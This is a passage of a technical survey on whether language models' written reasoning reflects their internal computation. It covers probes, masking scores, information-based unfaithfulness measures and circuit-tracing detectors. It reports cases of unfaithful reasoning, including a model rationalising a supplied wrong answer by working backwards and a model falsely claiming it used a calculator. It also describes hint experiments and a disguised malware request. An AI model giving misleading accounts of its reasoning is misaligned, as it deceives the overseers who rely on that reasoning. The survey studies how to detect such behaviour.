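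The gap between the text-editing and patching scores shrank from 20.2 points on 2-hop puzzles to 6.6 on 6-hop puzzles. It shrank because the text-editing score fell, from at least 95% to at most 86%, while the patching score stayed about the same. The paper takes the larger gap on easy puzzles as a sign that text editing misleads most there. But if the model ignored its steps on easy puzzles, the patching score should have been lower there, not about the same. So the experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but gives little reason to think text editing is the one that is wrong.

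### Reading a proof graph from internal states

Patching tests one step at a time, whereas Zhong and colleagues tried to recover a whole graph at once with probes. Most of the problems they used come from ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles with known proofs. In one puzzle, Fiona is cold, and the rules say that cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. The proof that Fiona is nice is a graph in which "Fiona is green" supports three later conclusions.

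They trained three probes on properties of these graphs:

- **Depth** is a statement's position in the proof, counted along the longest route to the conclusion. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "Fiona is green" 1, and "Fiona is nice" 5.
- **Distance** is the number of edges on the longest route between two statements, where there is a route.
- **Adjacency** is whether an edge joins two statements directly.

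The researchers gave the model the facts and rules followed by a single statement from the proof, then averaged its internal states over the words of that statement. The probes were simple. The depth probe, for example, was a single weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged state. To rebuild the graph, they pointed every edge from a shallower statement to a deeper one. They gave each statement except the conclusion its most probable outgoing edge and added other edges that passed thresholds for adjacency and distance.

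In Qwen3-14B, all three probes worked best around layer 25 of 40. In one example, the graph rebuilt from layer 22 contained five of the six correct edges and few false ones. On average across the test problems, the rebuilt graphs recovered true edges more reliably than they avoided false ones. The probes did much worse when the model was given the statement without the facts and rules, or when they used word counts instead of the model's internal states. Their performance almost vanished when the researchers shuffled the correct labels. These controls make it unlikely that the probes were merely memorising or relying on the vocabulary of single statements.

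They don't rule out another simple cue. Premises appear word for word in the prompt and derived conclusions don't, so a probe could partly predict depth by detecting whether the model had already seen the sentence. A control based on exact matches with the prompt would measure how much this contributes.

The probes' target is a correct proof, not the argument the model writes. In the main experiment, the model hasn't written anything when it is probed. For mathematics problems, another model extracted the target graph from a worked solution, and for programming problems, the researchers derived it from a reference program. A model could therefore score badly even if its states perfectly represented a different valid proof, and it could score well while writing a false argument if its states represented the target proof.

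The researchers also tracked the probes' results as the model wrote. The rebuilt graphs became more accurate in runs that ended with a correct answer and changed little in runs that ended with a wrong one. The model may have been organising the proof internally, or the probes may have been recovering the graph from the text, since a successful run writes out more of the correct proof and the model's states reflect what it has written so far. The scores don't measure whether the written graph matches the internal one. Measuring that would require probes trained on arguments models wrote, including wrong ones, and evidence that the model uses the information the probes read.

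### Steering towards the correct proof

Zhong and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B uses the information that the probes detect. After the model had written 384 tokens, they adjusted its internal states at the places where it had mentioned statements from the proof, so that the probes' readings moved closer to the correct graph. The change was at most 0.1% of the size of the original states. The model then continued writing from the altered states.

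They did this three times for each of 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong. Without the nudge, 47 of the 363 continuations were correct. With one nudge, 63 were correct, and with two more nudges later in the text, 73 were. On problems the model had originally got right, the number of correct continuations hardly changed. It was 332 without the nudge and between 331 and 336 with nudges.

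The result suggests that the states the probes read can affect the answer. But the researchers calculated each nudge from the correct proof, so it may have given the model information it didn't have. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was already using the proof's structure. They compared the nudges only with no nudge. Random nudges of the same size, and nudges towards a plausible but wrong graph, would show whether the content of the graph mattered. If a wrong graph led the model to the particular wrong conclusion that graph implied, that would be much better evidence that the model uses the structure.

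### Information a model has but doesn't use

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model does not use to produce its answer. *Parasite Features* describes an extreme case, an artificial neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, yet removing the neuron would not change the network's output. According to Geiger and colleagues, part of a system represents a property, in the sense that matters for explanation, only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get the property wrong.

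Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured separately what information was present and whether the model used it. They had five models answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal state into a small number of active features, and treated each feature as a concept. They then identified the concepts that were active in both runs at the point of answering, removed them from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

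Removing shared concepts affected the answer much more than removing the same number of other active concepts chosen at random, which had almost no effect. But the degree of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above its median, the effect was also above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Concepts that affected the answer did not always appear in the written reasoning.

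This experiment shows that a direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after a chain of thought. That could be true even if the model ignored every sentence of the chain, so the experiment doesn't identify which written steps the final answer depends on. The study also included only questions on which the direct answer and the answer after reasoning agreed. The experiment does show why a comparison that relies on reading a network's internals also needs an intervention.

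### Latent Debate

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, extract arguments from a model's internal states when it is asked whether a claim is true or false. For each of the last few tokens of the prompt, and for every layer except the last, they convert the internal state into scores for the words "True" and "False". A state counts as an argument for the claim if it favours "True" and against it if it favours "False".

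They then connect the arguments. Within each layer, every token's argument influences the next one to the right, and the rightmost argument also influences the rightmost one in the layer above. If two connected arguments have the same sign, the link is support, and otherwise it is attack. An argument starts with a strength τ between −1 and 1. If E is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments that point to it, its own final strength is

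σ = tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh|E|)

For example, an argument with τ = 0.5, an attacker at −0.35 and a supporter at 0.6 has E = 0.25 and a final strength of 0.62. The argument at the top right gives the verdict. The researchers compared this verdict with the model's own answer on six sets of 500 claims. The table shows average agreement, in per cent:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
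|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Debate | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Average of all the states | 80.0 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Top-right state alone | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

In two of the three models, a single state predicted the answer better than the whole debate. This is unsurprising because that state is one layer from the output, but it means high agreement is little evidence for the arguments and links around it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage over simpler ones in this respect. They defend it as a model of the network's internal structure as well as its output.

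The links only weakly support that defence, because the researchers chose the pattern instead of measuring which states influenced which. In a transformer, each token can draw on all earlier tokens, and its state passes up through the layers. When the researchers tried a pattern closer to this, linking every argument to all later ones in its layer and to the same token in all higher layers, average agreement for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.3% to 47.8%.

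Agreement can also improve while the detection of false answers gets worse. With a different method of converting states into words, agreement for a Llama model rose from 86.6% to 93.2%, but the score of a classifier that used the debate to detect false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the original method, disagreement in the middle layers was the best sign that an answer was false. So the states contain information about errors, whether or not the graph correctly describes how they interact.

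Researchers could test the links by swapping states. If one state attacks another, replacing the attacking state with a supporting state from a different claim should raise the other state's score for "True" by roughly the amount the formula predicts. Even a successful test would only concern arguments that the researchers had assigned to internal states. The model writes only a verdict in these experiments, so there are no written steps to compare those arguments with.

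## Comparing the two structures edge by edge

To compare a written argument with its internal dependencies, a researcher needs a graph of each for the same text. Two studies from 2026 come close. *ReasoningFlow* compares annotated edges with a measure of how much each step affects each later one. Liu and colleagues estimate what share of the information a step takes from earlier steps comes through its written premises.

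### Predicting written edges from masking scores

*ReasoningFlow* measured dependence between steps with the attention-blocking method of Bogdan and colleagues. The method masks one step so that no later token can attend to it, then measures how much this changes the model's probabilities for each token of a later step. The paper applied it to QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and advanced science questions.

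KL divergence measures the shift, and it is zero if masking changes nothing. The score for a pair of steps is the average logarithm of this divergence over all the tokens in the later step.

The researchers used these scores to predict which pairs have an edge in the written graph. A high threshold predicts few edges, and lowering it finds more of the real ones but usually adds more false ones. The researchers plotted precision against recall and compared the curve with two simpler methods. The masking scores beat random guessing, but they were not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest one, two, three or more steps before it, for either model on either set of questions.

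Random guessing is easy to beat here because few pairs of steps have an edge. QwQ-32B's mathematics solutions average about 456 steps, or roughly 104,000 pairs, and with between 1.3 and 2 incoming edges per step, fewer than 1% of those pairs have an edge. The nearest-steps rule is a much harder baseline to beat, and it requires no access to the network. An overseer who used masking scores to confirm the arrows in an argument would learn little more from them than from the positions of the steps.

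### Why the scores and the edges disagree

*ReasoningFlow* presents the result as evidence that the two structures differ. To check whether annotation errors were responsible, it examined 30 pairs with extremely high masking scores but no written edge. The annotation had missed an edge in 7 of them (23.3%). In the other 23, the steps were either clearly unconnected or connected only through other steps.

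It would help to know how many of the 23 pairs were connected through other steps, because those pairs may not be disagreements. Suppose step A supports B, and B supports C. The written graph has no arrow from A to C, but masking A stops B's tokens from drawing on it, which changes the internal states at B that the model uses to predict C. A high score for A and C may therefore reflect the written route through B. Counting a prediction as correct when any written path joins the two steps would show how much this matters. The check also covered only pairs without an edge, so it doesn't explain why some pairs with an edge had low scores.

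Part of the mismatch could come from the masking score, which is noisy. Bogdan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between it and their resampling method. Two measures of dependence that correlate this weakly can't both match the written graph closely.

Averaging logarithms can also rank a premise that supplies one crucial number below a sentence that slightly affects the phrasing throughout. Suppose a later sentence has ten tokens, and an earlier step determines only the number in it. Masking that step might produce a divergence of 1 for the number and 0.001 for each of the other nine tokens. Masking a different step might produce a divergence of 0.01 for all ten. Masking the first step causes about ten times as much total change, but its average logarithm (base 10) is −2.7, compared with −2 for the second, so the first step gets the lower score.

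The annotation is noisy too. A Gemini model drew the edges, and its agreement with people was far from perfect, so even a flawless measure of dependence would appear to make mistakes. The annotation could also favour the nearest-steps rule, because the model was instructed that the source of an edge usually lies close to its destination, apart from a few edge types. If the model picked a nearby step when it was unsure, its errors would make the rule look more accurate than it is.

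Repeated premises create another mismatch because the scheme draws an edge only from a premise's first appearance. If a model states a total in step 5, repeats it in step 80 and uses it in step 81, the written edge runs from step 5 to step 81. Masking step 5 may have little effect because the copy in step 80 remains visible. The masking score would then miss the annotated edge and indicate one from step 80 instead, although the text and the model rely on the same fact. Edges from plans and remarks also differ from edges between premises and conclusions, so separate results for "infer" edges would be more relevant to arguments.

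Repeating the comparison on the 31 hand-annotated solutions could remove much of the annotation noise. All 31 were written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a closely related model.

Distance is a simpler explanation for the whole pattern. Most written premises appear shortly before the step that uses them, so any score that falls with distance will beat random guessing, whether or not it responds to premises. *ReasoningFlow* concludes that distance is the main reason its masking scores predict edges at all.

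Masking may add information even if it predicts the written edges no better than distance does. The nearest-steps rule might find the short edges while masking finds some of the long ones, and the two curves could still look the same. A better test would compare pairs of steps that are equally far apart. Among pairs exactly ten places apart, for example, it would check whether those with a written edge have higher masking scores than those without one. If they do, masking detects something about the argument that position doesn't reveal.

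The deletion test could provide a second measure. It excludes the step immediately before the target, so the nearest-steps rule would lose its easiest predictions. It also leaves out borderline results. Levy and colleagues rated how closely each regenerated step matched the original in meaning, and counted a dependence only when the rating was 2 or lower and independence only when it was 8 or higher. Masking scores every pair, including the many with tiny effects. The deletion test has the weakness of also responding to changes in phrasing and order, but agreement between the two measures would be hard to attribute to distance alone.

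The experiment therefore shows that this masking score can't validate the edges of a written argument. It remains unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the model rather than from the two imperfect maps of its reasoning.

### Information from the stated support

Liu and colleagues measure how much information about a step comes from its written support and how much comes from the rest of the preceding text, so they don't have to decide whether each measured dependence is strong enough to count as an edge.

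A step's support is a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the problem, the step follows. "Smallest" means that removing any member would break the inference. For a step A, let q be the problem, S the support of A, and R all the other earlier steps. The chain rule of information theory then gives

I(A; S, R | q) = I(A; S | q) + I(A; R | q, S)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is the information the earlier steps give about A beyond what the problem gives. The first term on the right is the part from the support, and the second is what the other steps add once the support is known.

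Adding the first term over every step and the final answer gives D₂, the information from stated support. Adding the second gives D₁, the information from other history. The measure of unfaithfulness is

D₁ / D, where D = D₁ + D₂

For example, suppose a step contains one of 16 numbers, all equally likely to a model that has seen only the problem. The step's stated support narrows them to two, and the rest of the history determines which one it is. The earlier steps carry 4 bits of information about the number, because 16 is 2⁴. The stated support provides 3 of these bits and the rest of the history provides 1, so unfaithfulness is 1/4.

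Liu and colleagues estimate the two parts for a single response with KL divergence at each token. For D₁, they compare the model's probabilities given the full history with its probabilities given only the problem and the support. For D₂, they compare the probabilities given the support with those given the problem alone.

These calculations are approximate. Properly removing a step's influence would require averaging over everything the model might have written in its place. The researchers instead omit the step and have the model predict the next tokens from the shortened text. Those predictions may change simply because the text reads oddly with a gap in it.

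### The score on one problem

The researchers tested five models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and Omni-MATH-2, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In most of the tests, responses had numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, identified what supported each step.

One problem is to find the area of the region defined by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. Qwen3-30B rearranged the equation, completed the square, found a radius of 5 and correctly answered 25π. Each step follows from the one before it.

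| Step | Support | D₁ | D₂ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rearrange | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2. Complete the square | step 1 | 0 | 63.6 | 0% |
| 3. Find the radius | step 2 | 3.77 | 25.0 | 13.1% |
| 4. Find the area | step 3 | 2.77 | 39.8 | 6.5% |
| Answer | step 4 | about 0 | 4.17 | about 0% |
| Whole response | | 6.54 | 133 | 4.7% |

Step 2 must score zero because the only step before it is its support. For step 3, the only other source is step 1. The radius follows from the equation in step 2, so the 3.77 may reflect only step 1's influence on how the model worded step 3.

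Across the test questions, the same model's average unfaithfulness for whole responses was about 18% on MATH, 20% on Omni-MATH-2 and 26% on the Wikipedia questions. For the final answer alone, it was between 3% and 5.5%.

### Tests with private hints

To find out whether the score responds to hidden influences, the researchers gave models extra information and told them not to mention it. In one version, the prompt said that an expert endorsed the answer the model had originally given. In another, it supplied an outline made from the subgoals of the model's original response. They expected the endorsement to affect the final answer and the outline to affect the reasoning as a whole. These are the average unfaithfulness scores for Qwen3-30B, in per cent:

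| Questions | Part scored | No hint | Answer endorsed | Outline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.14 | 5.01 | 3.40 |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.65 | 17.24 | 18.92 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.93 | 6.21 | 4.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.69 | 19.61 | 20.51 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.45 | 7.73 | 6.08 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 25.97 | 24.22 | 32.84 |

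As predicted, endorsing the answer raised the answer's score but not the score for the whole response, which the outline did raise. In the circle problem, the endorsement raised the answer's score from almost zero to 12.5%. The derivations with and without the endorsement were equally valid and had the same written graph, so a judge who read both would have had no reason to treat them differently.

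The results for endorsed answers are more secure than those for the outline. They held on MATH when GPT-6.1 Terra extracted the graphs, and the answer's score rose from 9.2% to 18.5% when the model could lay out its reasoning freely. The outline had a small effect on mathematics, and the rise on MATH shrank from 1.27 points to 0.17 with GPT-6.1 Terra's graphs.

In another test, the prompt said that an expert considered the model's original answer wrong, and the researchers kept the cases in which the model changed its answer. Both scores rose on all three sets of questions, but four of the six increases for Qwen3-30B were smaller than the standard error of the score with the hint. The effect was much larger for Ministral-3-8B on the Wikipedia questions, where its answer score rose from 14.8% to 32.6%.

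These tests are less direct than they look, because the hint is part of the prompt and the score measures only what earlier steps contribute. An influence that runs straight from the prompt to the answer, like the engineer's remark in the bridge example, belongs to neither D₁ nor D₂. A hint can still raise the score by making the stated support less informative. Suppose the support supplies 4 bits about the answer and the other steps supply 0.1, which makes unfaithfulness 2.4%. If the prompt then includes the answer, the support may supply only 1 bit beyond what the prompt supplies. Unfaithfulness rises to 9.1%, even though the answer depends on the other steps no more than before.

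This explanation assumes that the researchers kept the hint in the prompt when they calculated the scores, as their formula implies. They report the ratio for these tests but not its two parts. If D₂ fell and D₁ stayed the same, the score would show that the written argument had become redundant. An overseer would want to know that too, but it differs from finding a hidden dependence between steps.

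The effect is also small, which limits its use on a single response. Endorsing the answer raised Qwen3-30B's average answer score on MATH by about 2 points, but the average was 9.2% even without a hint when the model chose its own format. Without a comparable response to the same question, an overseer couldn't tell whether a score of 6% indicated a hidden hint.

### Uncertainty and correctness

Answers with higher unfaithfulness tended to be less certain. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The rank correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness and its entropy ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the combinations of model and question set they report. For D₁ alone, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.88.

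Some of this correlation may come from how models finish their responses. When the last step already states the answer, the model only has to copy it. The model will then be nearly certain, and removing the other steps will make almost no difference, so entropy and D₁ will both be close to zero. When the last step leaves something to work out, both can be higher.

The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it fell from 0.39 at the answer to −0.48 for steps at least four edges away. Unfaithfulness of the whole response was only weakly related to uncertainty about the answer. Low confidence in an intermediate step therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the step has a hidden source.

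The link with correctness was weaker still. Liu and colleagues measured it with Cliff's δ, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a right one, minus the chance that it scores lower. In the main experiments, δ ranged from −0.12 to 0.25 for answer unfaithfulness and from −0.25 to 0.22 for whole responses. A debate judge therefore could not use the score to decide which side was right.

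Wrong answers from Qwen3-30B took more information from their stated support than right ones did. On MATH, δ for the answer's D₂ was 0.53, so a wrong answer would have the higher value about 76% of the time, assuming no ties. This may be because wrong answers are harder to predict from the problem alone, so the model has to get more of the answer from its own steps. The result also fits the difference between validity and faithfulness, since a model can closely follow an invalid derivation.

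The researchers also used the written graph to find steps with no path to the answer, removed them, and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set, and the largest drop was 3.3 points. This is evidence that those steps do little for the answer, as the graph implies. Also testing the removal of an equal number of steps that do have a path would make the evidence stronger, because the models may be able to answer from the final step alone.

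### Steps with more than one support

A step can follow from several sets of earlier steps, and the definition requires only one of them. Exact copies of a step cause fewer problems here than in an edge-by-edge comparison. If two steps state the same total and the support includes one of them, the other adds almost nothing, so D₁ stays low whichever copy the model used.

Separate reasons cause more trouble. Suppose a model writes that a lorry can't cross a bridge because the lorry is over the weight limit and because the bridge is closed. The answer follows from either reason, so a smallest support includes only one of them, even though the text gives both. If each reason alone is enough for the model to give the answer with full confidence, D₁ is zero whichever reason the model used, so the score can't reveal a wrong choice.

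If one reason shifts the model's answer more than the other, the choice can largely determine the score. Suppose the probability of "no" is 50% with neither reason, 90% with the weight alone, 60% with the closure alone and 95% with both.

| Support chosen | D₁ (bits) | D₂ (bits) | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.02 | 0.53 | 4% |
| Closure | 0.48 | 0.03 | 94% |

The model and its text are the same in both rows. The instructions to DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't settle such cases, because they required every earlier result that the step uses but also a set with no unnecessary results.

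Changing the model that extracts the graph made little difference. On MATH, the edges from DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had pairwise F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95, and average unfaithfulness for whole responses stayed between 19% and 21%. The models agreed with each other much more closely than *ReasoningFlow* found a model agreed with people. But the task was easier, with few steps in a fixed format, and the models may agree because they share the same tendencies. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the extracted graphs with human ones.

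### Wording, order and position

The score counts every change in the predicted words, including changes unrelated to the argument. If a step copies a phrase or a choice of symbols from a step outside its support, D₁ rises. The researchers excluded fixed labels such as "Result:" but scored all the wording after them.

When a step needs no earlier step, the definition gives it an unfaithfulness of 100% if any earlier step influences it. In one problem, the values of an unknown function f at the four points x, 2x, 2 − x and x + 1 always add up to x, and the task is to find f(0). Qwen3-30B substituted 0, 1, 2 and −1 for x in its first four steps, then combined the first two results to get −1/4. Each substitution follows directly from the problem, so its support is empty, its D₂ is zero, and any influence from earlier steps counts as D₁. Steps 2, 3 and 4 therefore almost certainly score 100%.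 Earlier steps are likely to influence them because repeating a number would add nothing, and because the model describes each substitution in similar words.

A mathematician would not call this hidden reasoning, because the written argument doesn't need an arrow from one substitution to the next. Steps of this kind may also help explain why the Wikipedia questions had the highest scores, since a step that only takes a fact from a passage also has an empty support. Liu and colleagues could distinguish the effects by scoring only the result of each step, or by reporting steps with an empty support separately.

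The distance between steps may also distort this score. In the circle problem, each step's support is the step just before it, so a high D₂ could mean that the model relied on its premise or on the latest text. A useful control would replace each support with the same number of nearest steps and recalculate the score. If the nearest steps accounted for as much information as the written premises, low unfaithfulness would be weak evidence that the model relied on those premises.

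Reordering the steps can help separate the effect of distance from the effect of support. Liu and colleagues rearranged responses so that each step still came after its support, which leaves the written graph unchanged. They ranked the original order among the alternatives by unfaithfulness, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For whole responses, its average rank was between 0.36 and 0.52, so models showed at most a modest preference for orders with low unfaithfulness. Because of this result, the researchers designed training objectives that favour faithful steps. The same rearrangements could test whether a premise with a high masking score keeps that score when it is moved further away. However, the model didn't choose to write the rearranged text, so it may react to it unusually.

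### Prediction and mechanism

Even perfect estimates of D₁ and D₂ would describe how earlier text changes the model's predictions, not how the network computes them. In the lorry example, if the model could add 18 and 6 directly from the prompt, removing the written total would barely change its predictions, and D₂ would be small. But in the actual run, the network might still have read the total from the text because that was easier. A step's score can therefore be near zero even when the model used that step.

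Liu and colleagues calculate their score only from token probabilities, so two networks that gave the same probabilities would receive the same score even if they computed them differently.

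## Comparing the text with traced circuits

Researchers have to follow the computation to tell such networks apart. Circuit tracing does this for one predicted token at a time and draws the result as a graph, which is the closest thing they have to an argument map of how the network produced that token.

### From a network to an attribution graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's state separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that MLPs are hard to interpret because a single meaningful feature is typically a combination of very many neurons. Their solution was the transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few active features at a time.

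Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach at Anthropic. They trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and put them in place of its MLPs. In the resulting replacement model, a researcher can often name a feature, such as "Texas" or "a sum ending in 5", by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the method calculates how strongly each active feature influences later ones:

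A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w is its effective influence on the target t per unit of activation, summed over all direct routes between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective influence of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, the edge has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, which determines whether it becomes active.

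Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. The remaining nodes and edges form the attribution graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. To test the first route, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones in the original model, which then answered Sacramento.

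### What replacement and pruning lose

The replacement model only approximates the original. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction only 50% of the time, on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoders' output and the original's, and hold the attention weights at their original values. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace an influence back past them. When a user disguised a request for malware as garbled text, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

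A replacement model can produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

A graph that holds attention fixed may not explain why the model used one part of a written argument and not another. In one multiple-choice question, the model correctly chose 1945, option B, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It omitted the computation that identified 1945 as correct, so the researchers had to investigate further to find features that respond to correct answers. Similarly, a graph could show that information from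 an earlier total reached a conclusion without explaining why the model attended to that total and not to another number.

Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. A missing edge in a pruned graph is therefore only weak evidence that one node didn't influence another.

Someone also has to interpret what is left. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that grouping the features of one graph by hand can take one to two hours. At that rate, a chain of 144 sentences would take at least 144 hours, even with only one token traced per sentence. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini do the grouping instead, for roughly 5 to 60 cents a graph. It found the intermediate place, such as Texas,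 in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

### Stated reasoning that differed from the trace

Anthropic's researchers found cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning did not match its attribution graph. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the work, describes two. In one, the researchers gave the model a mathematics problem and a supposed solution to check. The model wrote reasoning that justified an incorrect solution, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the solution it was given. In the other, they gave it the same problem without a solution. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. On a simpler problem, the text and the graph matched.

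In the first case, the supplied answer helped to determine the steps, although the text presents the steps as support for the answer. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's account of the research, compared this to the way Claude writes rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing those features changed the word at the end of that line. They found such plans in about half the poems they examined.

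Liu and colleagues assume that no step can depend on a later one. Planning complicates this assumption because, although a step can't depend on words the model hasn't written yet, it can depend on an internal plan for them.

A person made each of these comparisons by examining the text and the graph. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs and chose cases where the method worked, so the examples don't show how common such mismatches are.

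### Predicting errors from the graph of a step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the human reader with a classifier, a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They fitted Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and had it work through true-or-false expressions, arithmetic and school word problems. They built an attribution graph for each written step and summarised it as a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. The classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

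The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | CRV | Best method without circuits |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

These are clear improvements, but CRV would still raise many false alarms. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of incorrect steps, it also flagged 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. It also transferred poorly between tasks, scoring 57.0% on word problems after training on arithmetic alone, which was below the best simple method. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this.

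The connections in the graph contributed little to the classifier's score. When Zhao and colleagues left out the measures of how features were connected, the score on arithmetic fell only from 92.5% to 90.9%. When they instead left out the measures of how active and influential the features were, it fell to 88.3%. The classifier's success is therefore only limited evidence that the shape of the graph matters.

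They also used the graphs to correct mistakes. When the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced it to unusually high activity in a feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They present these repairs as a proof of concept, so it is unclear how often the approach would work.

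CRV predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. In the multiplication example, the step was wrong but probably faithful, since the model wrote that it was multiplying and a multiplication feature drove the result. If a model wrote a correct step to justify an answer it had been given, the step would be labelled correct, and CRV would be right to pass it. The training labels contain no information about faithfulness. For the two kinds of expression, a step kept its label only if a judge model and an automatic check agreed on it. For word problems, the label came from the judge model.

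### How CIE-Scorer builds its graphs

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, which builds one graph from a model's circuits and another from its displayed reasoning. CIE-Scorer classifies the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance between the graphs exceeds a threshold.

Tracing every token of a long chain takes too much memory, so the method first selects a few tokens from each sentence:

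1. It measures the model's uncertainty at each token by entropy and discards the tokens with the lowest entropy.
2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. A weighted average of the change in the sentence's meaning and the change in the model's later predictions gives the token's necessity.
3. It rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the tokens with the highest importance, avoiding redundant ones:

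importance = necessity × (1 + β × entropy)

When β is 0.5, a token with a necessity of 0.6 and an entropy of 1 scores 0.9, so it ranks above a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an entropy of 0, which scores 0.8.

The method then traces a small circuit for each sentence, working back from the last selected token and counting only features at the selected tokens as sources. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and roughly halved peak memory use. A graph neural network converts each circuit into a list of numbers that serves as the sentence's internal representation. For the external representation, the method averages the model's internal states at layer 15 over the sentence's words, and a small network converts the average to the same format.

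Each set of representations becomes a graph by the same rule. If x_i represents sentence i, the edge from it to a later sentence j has the weight

A(i, j) = [1 if j = i + 1, otherwise 0] + λ × max(0, cos(x_i, x_j))

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The method therefore links each sentence to the next one and to any later sentence with a similar representation. It then scales the weights on the links leaving each sentence so that they add up to 1.

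### Distance between two graphs

To compare the graphs, Shen and colleagues use the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It pairs the nodes of one graph with those of the other and adds two costs. One is the difference in content between paired nodes, and the other is the difference in edge weights between corresponding pairs. The distance is the lowest total cost that any pairing can achieve:

FGW = min over π of Σ [ α(A₁(i, j) − A₂(k, l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖² ] π_ik π_jl

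The sum runs over all nodes i and j in the first graph and k and l in the second. A holds the edge weights, and X holds the sentence representations. The number π_ik is the share of weight that pairs node i with node k, so one node can be split among several. The setting α determines how much structure counts relative to content.

Suppose a text presents step 1 as supporting step 2 and step 2 as supporting step 3, but inside the model steps 1 and 2 each feed directly into step 3. Every edge has weight 1.

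| Edge | Text | Internal | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 → 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

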